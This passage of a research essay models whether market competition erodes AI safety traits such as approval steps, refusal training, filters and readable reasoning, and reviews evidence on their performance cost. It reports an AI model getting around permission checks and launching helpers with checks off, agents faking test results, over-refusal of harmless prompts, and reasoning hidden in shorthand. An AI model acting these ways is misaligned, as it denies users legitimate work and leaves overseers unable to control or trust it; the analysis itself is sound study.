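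Even if buyers can always tell sound machines from faulty ones, which are designed to build more than one copy, this protects the sound machines only if it affects prices. If every machine sells at the same price, the faulty ones take over. If buyers pay nothing for faulty machines, a firm that owns one would lose money by letting it build the extra copies, so the firm supplies less electricity.

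If buyers see nothing, all machines get the same electricity, and any machine that builds more than one copy outgrows the sound ones. In the more realistic intermediate case, buyers see a noisy count of the machines a seller produced.

For example, suppose the noise never exceeds 0.1 machines either way, and larger errors are steadily rarer, with their probability density falling in a straight line to zero at that limit. A sound machine's signal then never exceeds 1.1. Even if buyers scrap all the copies whenever the signal is higher than that, small faults survive:

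| Extra copies built | Chance that buyers notice | Growth factor per cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12.5% | 0.92 |
| 2% | 2% | Just under 1 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 1.005 |
| 0.5% | 0.125% | 1.004 |

Halving the fault halves its reproductive advantage but cuts the chance of detection by three quarters.

Small faults can survive only if large errors are rare. If every error between −0.1 and 0.1 were equally likely, buyers would notice a 1% fault 5% of the time, and its growth factor would be 0.96. Halving the fault would also halve the chance of detection, so small faults would die out too. Ely and Szentes exclude this case by assuming that the noise has a continuous density. This assumption is reasonable for most measurements, but without it "even the slightest imperfection" is too strong a summary.

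The theorem also doesn't bound how long the takeover takes. In the example with tapering noise, the most successful fault gains 0.5% per cycle, so it takes about 1,400 cycles to grow from 1% of machines to 90%. If the noise were ten times smaller, the gain would be only 0.005% per cycle, and the same growth would take more than 100,000 cycles. Better monitoring can therefore delay the takeover for a long time, even if it can't make the efficient economy stable.

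### What people have to observe

The models reach different conclusions largely because they assume that people can observe different things.

| Model | What people observe | How they make mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Lo and Zhao | Whether each instance helped | With a fixed probability, 1 − q |
| Brennan and colleagues | Which choice each copy made | They don't |
| Ely and Szentes | How many machines a seller built | Noise hides small faults better than large ones |

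In Lo and Zhao's model, a lineage that helps slightly less often is restored proportionally less. In Ely and Szentes's model, a machine that deviates slightly almost certainly goes unpunished. Ely and Szentes's model seems closer to the truth for traits that come in degrees. Buyers can easily find out that an invoice agent has no approval step. They are much less likely to notice that a new version asks for approval of payments above $105 instead of $100, and a long series of such changes could leave an approval step that almost never operates. Rewards should therefore work better for traits that a simple test can confirm than for traits like candor.

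Consistent mistakes in an evaluation are worse than random ones. A companion paper, *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026), models AI systems that generate several variants of themselves and keep the ones that score best on an evaluation. If the evaluation favors the wrong behavior, trying more variants only makes the system adopt that behavior faster, while its scores keep improving. Selection on real outcomes can eventually correct this, but perhaps slowly. Buyers would make this kind of mistake if they rewarded agents for the number of approval requests they made, because an agent could score well by asking before it bought stationery but paying large invoices without asking.

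None of these papers measures how accurately real buyers reward safe behavior. One could estimate this accuracy, q, by having independent inspectors test a sample of agents, then checking how often extra business went to those that passed and how often to those that failed. In the example with p = 0.02 and c = 0.10, 80% accuracy would be too low for restoration alone to preserve the trait at all, but a reward equal to 17% of normal growth would still offset all the growth lost to the trait.

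## Does the prediction hold when variants are few or spread by other rules?

Rewards change how well cautious variants perform, but the prediction also depends on how customers respond to performance. The replicator equation assumes that a variant's growth rises in proportion to its performance and that there are so many copies that luck doesn't matter. The two-variant version also assumes that the variants differ only in the safety trait.

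Theorems in this area define a dominated type as one that always has a lower payoff, meaning that it always performs worse. The proof that dominated types go extinct relies on growth rates. If customers choose in a way that lets a worse-performing agent grow faster than its rival while it is rare, the proof doesn't apply, because worse performance no longer means lower fitness.

### How customers switch

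As explained earlier, an agent dies out if a single rival always performs better, under any rule that makes better performers grow faster. If only a blend of rivals always performs better, the agent's survival can also depend on the relationship between performance and growth. Hofbauer and Weibull (1996), in *Evolutionary Selection against Dominated Strategies*, studied rules under which growth depends only on current performance. They found that such an agent is certain to die out only if the relationship is *convex*, meaning that each extra unit of performance adds at least as much growth as the one before. If extra performance brings less and less extra growth, the agent survives in some markets.

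Viossat gives a simple example, shown here with invented numbers. Two fast invoice agents alternate, one completing 90 tasks in the months when the other completes 10. A cautious agent completes 45 every month, always fewer than the 50 completed by an equal mix of the two fast agents. If growth is proportional to tasks completed, the cautious agent dies out. If growth is proportional to the square root of tasks completed, each fast agent averages (9.5 + 3.2)/2 = 6.3, while the cautious one scores 6.7 every month and takes over. Customers would produce this square-root pattern if a terrible month put them off more than an excellent month attracted them.

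Having few variants does little to protect the approval step. The most obvious rival to a cautious agent is the same agent with the approval step switched off, and that one variant completes more tasks every month.

As noted earlier, separate rounds of adoption can also keep an agent in the market when it is outperformed only by a blend of other agents, not by any single one. *On the Evolution of Optimizing Behavior* (Dekel and Scotchmer, 1992) gives an example in which three types beat one another in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Each earns 1 against its own type, 2.35 against the type it beats and 0 against the type that beats it. A fourth type earns 1.1 against all three. An equal blend of the three would earn about 1.12, so the fourth type is never the best choice. But in separate rounds, the market shares of the three swing more and more widely, until one type at a time has nearly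 the whole market and the average payoff is close to 1. The fourth type then earns more than the average, so its share grows. Dekel and Scotchmer prove that it dies out only if the other three start with exactly equal shares.

A cautious agent that does tolerably well in every market could survive among specialists in the same way. It would lose that protection if someone sold a product that split its work equally among the specialists, because customers could then adopt the winning blend directly. The fourth type might survive even if customers were more calculating. In another of Dekel and Scotchmer's examples, a dominated type survives alongside players who always choose whatever would have done best in the previous round.

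### Customers who browse a catalog

So far, customers have found new agents by seeing what others use. A customer might instead open a catalog, try an agent at random, and keep it if it beats the current one. An agent with a 1% share then gets as many trials as one with a 50% share.

*Survival of dominated strategies under evolutionary dynamics* (Hofbauer and Sandholm, 2011) shows that this can save a type even if a single rival always does better. The paper uses rock-paper-scissors with a gain of 1 for winning and a loss of 2 for losing, so the share of people using each move never settles. It then adds an inferior copy of scissors, which always earns d less than the original. When scissors is doing well, the copy usually also beats what most people are using, so people who come across the copy first switch to it. Some later switch to the original, but the copy gains new users the next time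 scissors does well.

In the simulations, the copy kept returning to at least 10% of the population when its handicap, d, was 0.31 or less, and to at least 1% when d was 0.66 or less. These handicaps are large, since a win is worth 1. When people compared a new option with the population average instead of their own current payoff, the copy kept returning to 10% only if d was 0.14 or less.

Pure imitation would eliminate the copy, but Hofbauer and Sandholm found that it can survive even if people imitate nine-tenths of the time and browse the rest. They also proved that for every rule meeting four conditions, there is a game in which a dominated type survives. The conditions are that growth changes smoothly with payoffs, types with higher payoffs tend to grow faster, change stops only when nobody could do better by switching, and some users switch to the best option even when nobody is using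 it.

However, this result requires customers to keep switching between agents. If the market has only a cautious agent and a faster one, nobody who compares them switches from the fast one to the cautious one, so the cautious agent dies out even if everybody browses. The result could apply to the fraud cycle described earlier, in which checking agents, fast agents and fraudulent agents displace one another in turn. If the checking agent came in versions with and without an approval step, customers fleeing fraud might take whichever version they found first.

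A trait that lowers performance can survive even in a settled market if customers' errors are large relative to the difference in performance. Under the *logit* rule, customers choose afresh each time, with random errors of typical size η. In a market of two agents, the one that performs worse by d settles at a share of 1/(1 + e^(d/η)), which is 40% if d is 0.4 times η and under 1% if d is five times η.

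### Customers who ask around or keep the default

Imitation can also favor rare types. In *Survival of dominated strategies under imitation dynamics*, Mertikopoulos and Viossat (2022) consider people who want to hear about something new. If the first person they ask uses the same product as they do, they ask someone else. Users of a common product are more likely to ask twice, so they have more chances to hear about a rare one.

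In one version, people ask at most twice, then adopt what they hear about with a probability proportional to its performance, without comparing it with what they have. If the worse of two agents performs r times as well as the better one, their equation simplifies to a long-run share of

(2r − 1)/(1 + r)

for the worse agent. An agent that performs 2% worse settles at 48%. The invoice agent that completes 80 tasks while its rival completes 100 settles at one third, and an agent less than half as good as its rival dies out.

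These customers sometimes swap a better agent for a worse one, which is realistic only if they don't test agents before switching. If they compare the agents first, the worse one disappears from a market with only two agents. Mertikopoulos and Viossat show that a worse agent can still survive in markets that keep cycling, as in Hofbauer and Sandholm's game.

Other habits favor whichever agent is already common. Some people mainly want reassurance, and keep their current agent if either of two acquaintances uses it. If both use the other agent, they switch to it with a probability proportional to its performance. The worse agent then takes over if its starting share exceeds 1/(1 + r), where r is its performance divided by the better agent's. This threshold is 50.5% for an agent that performs 2% worse and 56% for the slow invoice agent. A cautious agent that is already the usual choice could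 therefore remain dominant over a faster newcomer. The same habit would keep out a cautious newcomer, even one that performed somewhat better than the established agent.

Simply forgetting to reconsider slows the trait's disappearance but does not prevent it. If only a tenth as many customers review their choice each month, whichever agent they use, a decline that would have taken 34 months takes 340.

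None of these papers measured how people choose AI agents. Researchers could ask customers who switched what they had compared, and check whether rare agents gain more new customers per existing user than otherwise similar common ones. If they don't, this kind of survival is unlikely.

### When there are only a few variants

In a small population, luck can eliminate a good variant or spread a bad one. The standard way to calculate the chances is the *Moran process*, which keeps the number of copies fixed at N. Each step duplicates one copy, chosen with probability proportional to its fitness, and removes one copy at random. Eventually one type takes over the whole population, which is called *fixation*.

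If the safety trait multiplies fitness by r, and i copies have it at the start, the trait reaches fixation with probability

(1 − 1/rⁱ)/(1 − 1/rᴺ)

With no disadvantage, the probability is simply i/N. A 2% disadvantage means r = 0.98:

| Copies in the population | One copy has the trait, no disadvantage | One copy has it, 2% disadvantage | 90% of copies have it, 2% disadvantage |
|---|---|---|---|
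| 10 | 10% | 9.1% | 89% |
| 100 | 1% | 0.31% | 79% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1 in 29 billion | 13% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | Practically zero | 1 in 600 million |

In a population of ten, a trait that starts in nine copies has an 11% chance of disappearing, compared with 10% if it had no disadvantage. In a population of 10,000, the disadvantage determines the outcome. As a rough guide, luck dominates when the population size times the disadvantage is well below 1, and selection dominates when it is well above 1.

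The answer depends on what counts as a copy. A few companies train the strongest base models, the general-purpose models on which other products run, while customers run millions of configured agents. If the approval step is a setting that each customer can change, the population size N is in the millions and luck hardly matters. If a developer trains the habit of asking for approval into a base model, N is closer to the number of base models, because all the agents running on that model lose the habit together when the developer retires that model.

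The Moran process may not describe a population of ten base models well, because companies don't retire models at random and one executive's decision could remove a trait from a tenth of the population. The calculation does show that a small performance disadvantage is a weak predictor of which of ten models will prevail.

Even in an enormous population, news or outages can give a whole variant good and bad months. *The long-run behavior of the stochastic replicator dynamics* adds such shocks to each type's growth and proves that a strictly dominated type still dies out if the shocks are equally large for every type. Under suitable conditions, the shocks also eliminate weakly dominated types, which can otherwise survive. The result of the spam example, in which cautious agents settled at 49% of the market, may therefore depend on growth being perfectly predictable.

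### Traits that come in a bundle

Customers choose whole agents and usually can't combine the reasoning ability of one company's model with the approval habits of another's. If a cautious agent loses two percentage points of growth per cycle to its approval step but gains ten from better reasoning, it outgrows its rivals by eight percentage points per cycle. Its market share would rise from 10% to 90% in about 55 cycles, and the approval step would spread with it despite slowing its growth.

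Biologists call this *hitchhiking*, and harmful traits can spread this way too. In the arithmetic market run by Pilgrim and colleagues, every survivor in eight of the ten runs descended from one founder. Anything else in that founder's prompt could have spread too, whether or not it saved tokens.

Bundling makes the outcome less predictable even when there are many variants. Suppose there are ten models that nobody can copy or combine, and five have the safety trait. Their other qualities make their growth rates vary at random, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of ten percentage points, and the trait lowers growth by two points. The fastest-growing model, which eventually takes over, has the trait a little over 40% of the time. With a million models, half of them with the trait, the winner still has it a little over a quarter of the time. The trait often survives because differences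 in other qualities affect growth much more than the trait does.

This protection lasts only until somebody offers the advantage without the trait. A rival might match the better reasoning, or a customer might find a setting that turns off approval requests. The new version then has the full ten-point advantage and outgrows the cautious one by two points per cycle. If it starts at 0.1% of the market and the cautious agent has the rest, it needs about 345 cycles to reach half. With monthly cycles, that is nearly 29 years, and the cautious agent's developer might well find another advantage in that time.

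The takeover is much faster if customers can remove the trait from agents they already use. If 5% of the cautious agent's users turn off approval each month, half will have done so in about 14 months, before the two-point difference in growth has had much effect.

Some bundles may be harder to separate. If the training that makes a model stop before an irreversible payment also makes it notice wrong account numbers, removing the first habit could weaken the second. But in that case the approval habit lowers performance by less than two points, because removing it would also bring back some errors. Developers could test this by removing the trait from a strong model and measuring what else gets worse.

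### Do firms' market shares follow efficiency?

Economists have tested the replicator equation on ordinary companies, with productivity in place of fitness.

Bottazzi, Dosi and colleagues (2010), in *Corporate performances and market selection*, followed manufacturing firms with at least 20 employees in Italy from 1991 to 2004 and in France from 1989 to 2004. They compared each firm's productivity, measured as value added per worker, with its sales growth. Higher productivity went with faster growth in nearly every industry, but the link was weak. When they averaged over four or five years, they could not distinguish it from zero in about half the industries. Higher productivity predicted higher profit much better than it predicted faster growth.

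Dosi, Moschella and colleagues (2015), in *Productivity, market selection and corporate growth*, summarize the earlier result as 3% to 5% of the variance in growth rates. They point out that the earlier method compared each firm with its own average, and so missed any advantage that a firm had throughout. They corrected this in a study of 36,144 manufacturing firms for the years 2000 to 2007:

| | France | Germany | UK | US |
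|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance in sales growth that productivity explains (median industry) | 19% | 18% | 14% | 15% |
| Part of productivity growth due to workers shifting towards more productive firms (median industry) | 10% | −1% | 6% | 9% |

Almost all of the explained variance in firms' growth came from changes in their productivity. Firms that had just become more productive grew faster, but being more productive than other firms was barely associated with faster growth. Dosi and colleagues think the remaining biases in their method probably exaggerate the link between productivity and growth.

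A low percentage of explained variance does not by itself show that selection is weak, because a constant disadvantage accumulates over time while random fluctuations cancel out. In France, firms' growth rates had a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points. If half the firms had a trait that lowered annual growth by two points, the trait would explain only 0.25% of the variance but would still die out over a few centuries. If the trait lowered growth by 20 points, it would explain 25% of the variance, which would have been hard to miss in these studies.

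The finding about productivity levels is a bigger problem for the claim, because an agent that always waits for approval has a permanently lower level of productivity. Dosi and colleagues found that levels explain a share of the variance in growth very close to zero. If that share were 0.5%, a French firm about 65% more productive than average would grow only 1.4 points faster per year. A 20% loss of productivity, like that of the slow invoice agent, would lower growth by about 0.6 points. At that rate, a trait would take more than a thousand years to fall from 90% of the market to 1%.

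AI agents may face stronger selection than factories do, because a customer can replace software in an afternoon, while a manufacturer needs machines and staff before it can take a rival's orders. Dosi and colleagues also found stronger selection among small and medium-sized firms. In a 2017 study of newly founded US firms, Dosi, Pugliese and Santoleri found that more productive firms were more likely to survive, but relative productivity and profitability together accounted for only a modest part of the differences in exit rates. Theorists have not agreed on a better model. In 2023, Fontanelli surveyed three schools of thought on market selection that tried to reproduce the same facts about firms but explained selection in different ways.

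The studies of established firms followed whole companies, which can sell many products and change all of them. Most of the productivity growth in the four countries came from firms improving their own operations. An invoice company could similarly remove the approval step in a software update and keep every customer. The trait would disappear from all of its agents without any change in market shares.

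## Do safety-relevant traits cost performance?

An invoice company would remove its agent's approval step in an update only if it expected the agent to perform better without it. Customers would switch to a rival agent without the step only if they expected that agent to perform better. In both cases, the prediction that selection removes safety traits applies only to traits that cost performance, and "cost" can mean three different things.

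A trait can lower an agent's scores on capability tests, cause friction for users (such as delays, higher bills and refusals of harmless requests), or slow the growth of the agent's use. Only slower growth enters the replicator equation, and neither test scores nor user friction reliably predicts it. For example, a model that refuses to discuss viruses may lose biologists as users even if its test scores don't drop.

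The cleanest way to measure how a safety trait affects performance is to compare the same model with and without it. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) shows why comparisons between companies can mislead. Across 41 models from 12 developers, models with similar scores on knowledge tests differed in safety by developer. Among models from the same developer, the correlation between capability and safety averaged −0.14 on one measure of safety and +0.26 on another. Comparing a cautious company's model with a careless company's would mostly measure other differences between the companies.

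### Safety training and the alignment tax

Researchers call the loss of ability from safety training the *alignment tax* or *safety tax*. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines it as

tax = Φ(before) − Φ(after)

where Φ is the model's score on a set of general tests.

The early measurements are now mostly of historical interest. Askell and colleagues studied whether alignment training reduces performance in 2021. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), Lin and colleagues later found that training on human feedback made models worse at translation, reading comprehension and answering questions. Since 2025, research has moved to reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer.

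Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, started with s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model that gave harmful answers to 60% of harmful questions. They trained it on 1,000 example refusals, either direct ones with a short, fixed thought or ones with long reasoning. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, repeated the direct-refusal experiment on a smaller version of the model, then ran it again with example refusals that the model had rewritten in its own words.

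| Model and training examples | Average reasoning score | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| 32B model, direct refusals | 63.4 → 32.5 | 60.4% → 0.8% |
| 32B model, reasoned refusals | 63.4 → 56.3 | 60.4% → 30.8% |
| 7B model, direct refusals | 57.8 → 18.5 | 55.1% → 1.2% |
| 7B model, refusals in its own words | 57.8 → 48.7 | 55.1% → 1.9% |

(The two studies used different reasoning tests, so their scores aren't comparable with each other.)

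In the 7B model, rewording the examples recovered about three quarters of the lost ability and left the model almost as safe, though somewhat easier to trick with disguised requests. This suggests that most of the damage came from training the model on text unlike its own, and much less from learning to refuse. Xie and colleagues also found that reasoning got worse the further training moved the model from its original way of writing. Ten examples were enough to teach effective refusal.

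Huang and colleagues' results for another model, LIMO-32B, support the same conclusion. Reasoned refusals lowered its score on a set of graduate-level science questions from 49.5% to 41.4% without reducing its rate of harmful answers, which went from 29.5% to 30.5%.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, came close to eliminating the tax. They trained models on safety and reasoning problems together, and corrected each training step when the two aims conflicted. Let g_r be the change to the model's parameters that would most improve reasoning, and g_s the one that would most improve safety. If the two point partly in opposite directions, their product g_s·g_r is negative, and the method replaces g_s with

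g_s − (g_s·g_r / |g_r|²) g_r

The dot product of this new step with g_r is g_s·g_r − g_s·g_r = 0, so a small enough safety step leaves reasoning unchanged. Larger steps can still do some damage.

A 7B model's average capability score fell from 65.5 to 64.8, while its average safety score rose from 44 to 93. A 14B model's capability score rose slightly, from 73.4 to 73.8. DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, lost 1.3 points on a broad knowledge test. Averages can hide losses on particular skills, and the 7B model dropped six points on one of its two coding tests. The correction seems to account for only part of the success, since without it the 7B model scored 2.5 points lower on a math test and 1.2 points lower on that coding test.

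*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes a method that starts earlier. It adds synthetic documents to the text from which a model first learns language, with only a marginal effect on general capabilities. The paper also points out that developers are more likely to adopt safety techniques that are easy to add and do little damage. This is also a form of selection, but it acts on safety methods rather than on AI systems.

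The loss in capability scores ranges from very large to roughly zero, depending on how developers do the safety training. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) similarly concludes that the evidence is a reason to measure safety and usefulness together, but doesn't show that a loss is unavoidable. The largest losses come from a crude method that adds a short round of refusal training after all the other training. A company selling a model would be unlikely to release one that had lost half its reasoning ability.

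### Refusing dangerous requests

A model that has learned to refuse dangerous requests may also refuse harmless ones that look dangerous. Capability tests rarely contain such requests, so they barely measure this problem.

Before safety training, a 7B model trained by Sun and colleagues wrongly refused 5% of harmless prompts that superficially resembled harmful ones. Afterwards it refused 48% of them, though its capability score had barely changed. Adding harmless examples to the training cut wrongful refusals to 22%, while the share of harmful prompts it handled safely fell from 99% to 96%. By the usual definition this model had almost no safety tax, yet people who asked it innocent questions on touchy subjects would have found it very frustrating.

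Large commercial models do far better. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a model released in September, reports results for the model with no standing instructions and with the instructions Anthropic uses on its own website, which include safety guidance. The instructions cut the share of unsafe answers to harmful requests from 5.3% to 0.5%. They also raised the share of wrongful refusals from 0% to 0.34% on harmless prompts, but Anthropic had picked those prompts for their sensitive subjects, so ordinary requests should trigger fewer. Although the website's instructions also cover matters other than safety, the increase in wrongful refusals was small compared with the tenfold reduction in unsafe answers.

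Specialists have a worse time. *BioFirewall* (2026) describes a test in which three older Claude models screened biological sequences, some of them toxins and some harmless:

| Model | Toxins refused | Harmless sequences refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 83% | 38% |

The figures show that a model can refuse most toxins without refusing a third of everything else. They don't isolate how much refusing lowers performance, because they come from different models.

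### Filters around the model

Developers also run separate *classifiers* alongside a model. These are smaller AI systems that screen conversations and block dangerous ones. They are the easiest safety measures to evaluate, because anyone who controls the system can turn them off without changing the model.

Filters now need much less computation. Anthropic's 2025 system added 23% to the computation needed to run the model and blocked 0.38% of real traffic, about one request in 260. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a replacement that blocks 0.05%, or one in 2,000. It first checks the model's internal activity, which takes very little computation, and passes only suspicious exchanges to a classifier that needs more. Cunningham and colleagues report that this takes less than a fortieth of the computation of an intermediate design, which needed about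 50% more than the 2025 system. If the 23% figure carries over to newer models, the replacement adds just under 1% to the computation needed to run the model. It was also the hardest to get around of the systems they tested.

Another method that takes little compute is to have the model assess its own conversation after it replies. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, found that this caught 94% of the high-priority cases that a stronger classifier flagged, with false alarms in 1% of harmless conversations. The assessment adds only a few tokens and doesn't delay the answer. Its alarms help decide which conversations people should review, so a false one needn't inconvenience the user.

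Badly matched filters can still increase token use or block harmless prompts. In *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), one add-on guardrail, ECSO, typically raised token use to about 1.4 times the original, because it can call the model up to four times per question. Another, SAGE, added less overhead but refused between 76% and 100% of harmless prompts when it guarded a Gemini model and the prompts included a decoy image.

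The best comparison for a leading model is between Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic sells under different names but which have identical weights. Fable is open to anyone and has strict filters for biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos has looser filters and is available only to vetted organizations. When Fable's filters block a request, a weaker model, Claude Opus 5, can answer instead. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 engineering and science tasks, Anthropic measured 60.9% for Mythos and 55.8% for Fable. The gap of 5.1 points is about two standard errors, so chance could account for some of it. *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, a blog post by paddo (2026), reports that a footnote from Anthropic attributes the gap to the cybersecurity filters, though the tasks have nothing to do with hacking.

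Five points is a large difference in this market. Opus 5 scored 52.3%, so the filters removed more than half of the lead the new model would have had over it.

How much safety filters reduce performance depends on the task, so an office worker and a chemist could accurately report very different experiences of the same product. The newsletter article *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports independent tests of the earlier Fable 5, whose filters were stricter. The testing company Vals AI scored it at 75.1% on a general index when a weaker model answered the blocked questions, and at 74.9% when every blocked question counted as a failure. On graduate-level science questions, counting blocked questions as failures lowered the score from 93% to 56%.

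The measured rate of interruptions also depends on whether it is counted per session, per attempt or per step. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it said the filters triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. But in one set of long programming tasks with Fable 5.1, the weaker model took over at least once in 72% of attempts, while handling under 1% of all steps. False alarms that are rare enough to be negligible for a single question can regularly interrupt an agent that works for hours.

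These performance losses have been shrinking, partly because Anthropic's first filters were deliberately broad. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a retrained filter reduced biology-related interventions by about 85% within two months of launch. Professional work in fields such as virology still goes to the weaker model.

In the same announcement, Anthropic says that without the broad filter it would have held Fable 5 back for weeks or months. If so, the filter lowered the model's scores but increased its use and sales, because hardly anyone could have bought an unfiltered version. This depends on Anthropic's own rule against a general release without the filter, and on no other developer offering an equally capable model without one. For a rival with no such rule, adding a filter would lower scores without this gain in use.

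Users' reactions needn't be proportional to the traffic affected, either. In June 2026, Anthropic announced a safeguard that would silently worsen some replies about AI development, which it estimated would affect 0.03% of traffic. Willison (2026) records that the company withdrew the policy after an outcry from researchers. They probably objected more to the secrecy than to the amount of traffic affected.

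### Reasoning that people can read

If a reasoning model's chain of thought is readable, people can supervise the model by reading it. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) divides monitorability into *legibility*, whether a person can follow the reasoning, and *coverage*, whether the text includes all the reasoning the model needed for its answer. A model could lose either one if training rewarded it for reaching answers in fewer words or in a private shorthand.

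Whether readable reasoning lowers performance seems to depend on the task. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026), the correlation between a model's ability and the readability of its reasoning was weak, and its sign varied. For Qwen3-4B, it was negative in math and positive in coding. For a smaller DeepSeek model, it was positive in math and often negative elsewhere. These correlations can't establish what would happen to a given model if its developer stopped caring about readability. Testing that would require training the same model twice, once with a reward for readable reasoning and once without.

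Every written step uses tokens, which cost money. But the steps may also help the model reach the right answer. In the arithmetic market run by Pilgrim and colleagues, the agents that saved tokens by not showing their working also got far more answers wrong. As long as models need to write in order to think, coverage is partly a by-product of ability. Legibility is less protected, because models could reason just as well in a private shorthand that uses fewer tokens.

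### Waiting for approval

Approval pauses are the running example in this subject for good reason: it is hard to see how they could be free. Suppose an agent spends w minutes on each task and then waits d minutes for a person to reply. If it does nothing while it waits, its output falls to a fraction

w/(w + d)

of what it would otherwise be. The invoice agent that finishes 80 tasks while its rival finishes 100 must be waiting a quarter as long as it works, for example three minutes for every twelve.

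Much of this loss comes from poor design. If the agent starts the next invoice while it waits, it can finish nearly as many per day as its rival, though each payment still goes out later. If it asks only about the largest 5% of payments, average waiting time falls by a factor of about twenty. The reviewer's time is harder to save. A reviewer who spends thirty seconds on each of 100 daily requests loses fifty minutes a day, and will be tempted to stop reading them.

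Evidence from real use is indirect. When Anthropic monitored Mythos 5.1 inside the company, it found rare cases where the model worked around broken permission checks, and very rare cases where it launched helper agents with the checks turned off. This happened in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs, and the model was trying to finish the user's task. So the checks do sometimes obstruct an agent's work, but we can't tell much from these cases about how often that happens or how much respecting the checks slows an agent down. Timing the same agent on the same work with the approval step on and off would be an easy way to measure the slowdown.

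### Traits that may pay for themselves

Some safety-relevant traits are also things that customers want, so their cost could be zero or negative.

**Following instructions.** An agent that does only what its user asked is safer than one that improvises, and on some tests it also scores better. FrontierCode, a programming benchmark, fails any solution that edits files outside the task, even if the edit is helpful. When Anthropic let Fable 5.1 think for longer, it solved more of the underlying problems, but its score fell because it also made more small changes that nobody had requested. Telling it to be brief reduced these changes. A benchmark that counted only working code would have rewarded the longer thinking. As evidence on the other side, *Monitorability as a Free Gift* reports that a small model trained on following instructions had very readable reasoning but performed substantially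 worse.

**Admitting uncertainty.** The cost here depends almost entirely on the scoring. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses k points, and "I don't know" earns nothing. A model that is right with probability p gains on average by guessing only if p − k(1 − p) is positive, which means

p > k/(1 + k)

If a test doesn't penalize wrong answers, guessing always raises the expected score, and a model that doesn't answer when unsure will look less capable than it is. With a penalty equal to the reward for a right answer, the model should answer only when it is more than 50% confident.

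Suppose a model has a 95% chance of answering each of 60 questions correctly and a 30% chance on each of another 40. If it answers all 100, it can expect to get 69 right and 31 wrong. If it skips the 40 hard questions, it can expect to get 57 right and 3 wrong. Skipping them lowers its accuracy by 12 points, but raises its score from 38 to 54 if each error subtracts a point.

Anthropic found a similar pattern in two successive models. Mythos 5.1 declined to answer factual questions less often than Mythos 5, and gave both more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score was slightly lower, but the difference was within the margin of error. The models differ in many other ways, so this is only weak evidence that admitting uncertainty does little to lower a model's score when wrong answers are penalized. Customers may not penalize wrong answers this way, and some may prefer confident answers,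 much as many people like flattery.

**Resisting planted text.** An agent that reads web pages or emails may come across text that an attacker wrote to hijack it, such as an instruction to forward the user's passwords. Mythos 5.1 was Anthropic's most resistant model so far on an outside test of such attacks, and it also beat its predecessor on most tests of ability, so resistance and ability can improve together. These results don't compare the same model with and without the resistance, however, and a clumsy defense could easily reduce performance, for instance by making an agent ignore legitimate instructions in a document. But a business is unlikely to renew its contract for an agent that has leaked its customer list, so resistance probably helps adoption wherever agents read untrusted text.

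**Not cheating on tests.** A programming agent can pass a test without solving the problem, such as by writing code that recognizes the test and prints the expected answer. Suppose an honest agent solves 70 problems out of 100 and admits that it failed the rest, while a cheating agent solves the same 70 and fakes the other 30. If the buyer looks only at tests the agents can see, the cheating agent scores 100 and the honest one 70. If the buyer scores them on hidden tests, both get 70, and the honest agent is more useful because the buyer knows which problems are still unsolved.

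Evaluators already take precautions of this kind. ProgramBench, another coding benchmark, uses hidden tests. For Humanity's Last Exam, Anthropic has a second model review the transcripts, and marks an answer wrong if the first model looked it up on a site that discusses the exam. Where such checks work, honesty doesn't put a model at a disadvantage. Ordinary customers mostly don't have these checks, so like Ely and Szentes's buyers, they see only a noisy measure of output.

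### From friction to growth

These studies measured scores, friction or computing bills. None tracked whether a trait made customers leave, so none measured c.

A rough conversion is possible for wrongful blocks. If blocked users leave at a higher rate than they otherwise would, then

c ≈ (share of users blocked per cycle) × (extra share of those users who leave)

Suppose each user sends 300 requests a month, all of them harmless. A newer filter that blocks 0.05% of requests at random would interrupt about 14% of users in a month, and an older one that blocks 0.38% would interrupt about 68%. If one in fifty interrupted users leaves as a result, the newer filter drives away 0.3% of all users each month and the older one 1.4%. If systems with a safety trait lost an extra 0.3% of their users each month, the trait would take about two centuries to fall from 90% of the market to 1%.

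The one-in-fifty figure is the most important number here, and it is invented. A developer could estimate it by giving randomly chosen users a slightly stricter or looser filter for a few months and comparing how many stay. The filter also blocks biologists, chemists and security researchers more often than other users, so it could have almost no effect on most customers but drive away enough people in those fields for an unfiltered rival to take over there quickly.

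In the table, a negative cost means that the trait improves performance.

| Trait | Sign and size of the measured cost | Kind of cost | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety training of reasoning models | From a loss of 39 points to a small gain, depending on the method | Capability score | Strong for open models (same model before and after) |
| Refusing dangerous requests | Positive: wrongful refusals up 0.3 points in Fable 5.1, and 18 to 43 points in a 7B model | Friction | Fairly strong, but on prompts chosen to be difficult |
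| Safety filters | Positive: 5 points on Terminal-Bench for Fable 5.1 | Capability score | Fairly strong (identical weights), from one company |
| Safety filters | Positive: 0.05% of traffic blocked, and perhaps 1% more computation | Friction and computing | Fairly strong for blocking; the computation figure is an estimate |
| Readable reasoning | Sign varies with model and task | Capability score | Weak (correlations in small models) |
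| Pauses for approval | Almost certainly positive, size unknown | Friction and output | Weak (arithmetic and rare incidents) |
| Following instructions | Negative on FrontierCode, positive in one small model | Capability score | Weak and mixed |
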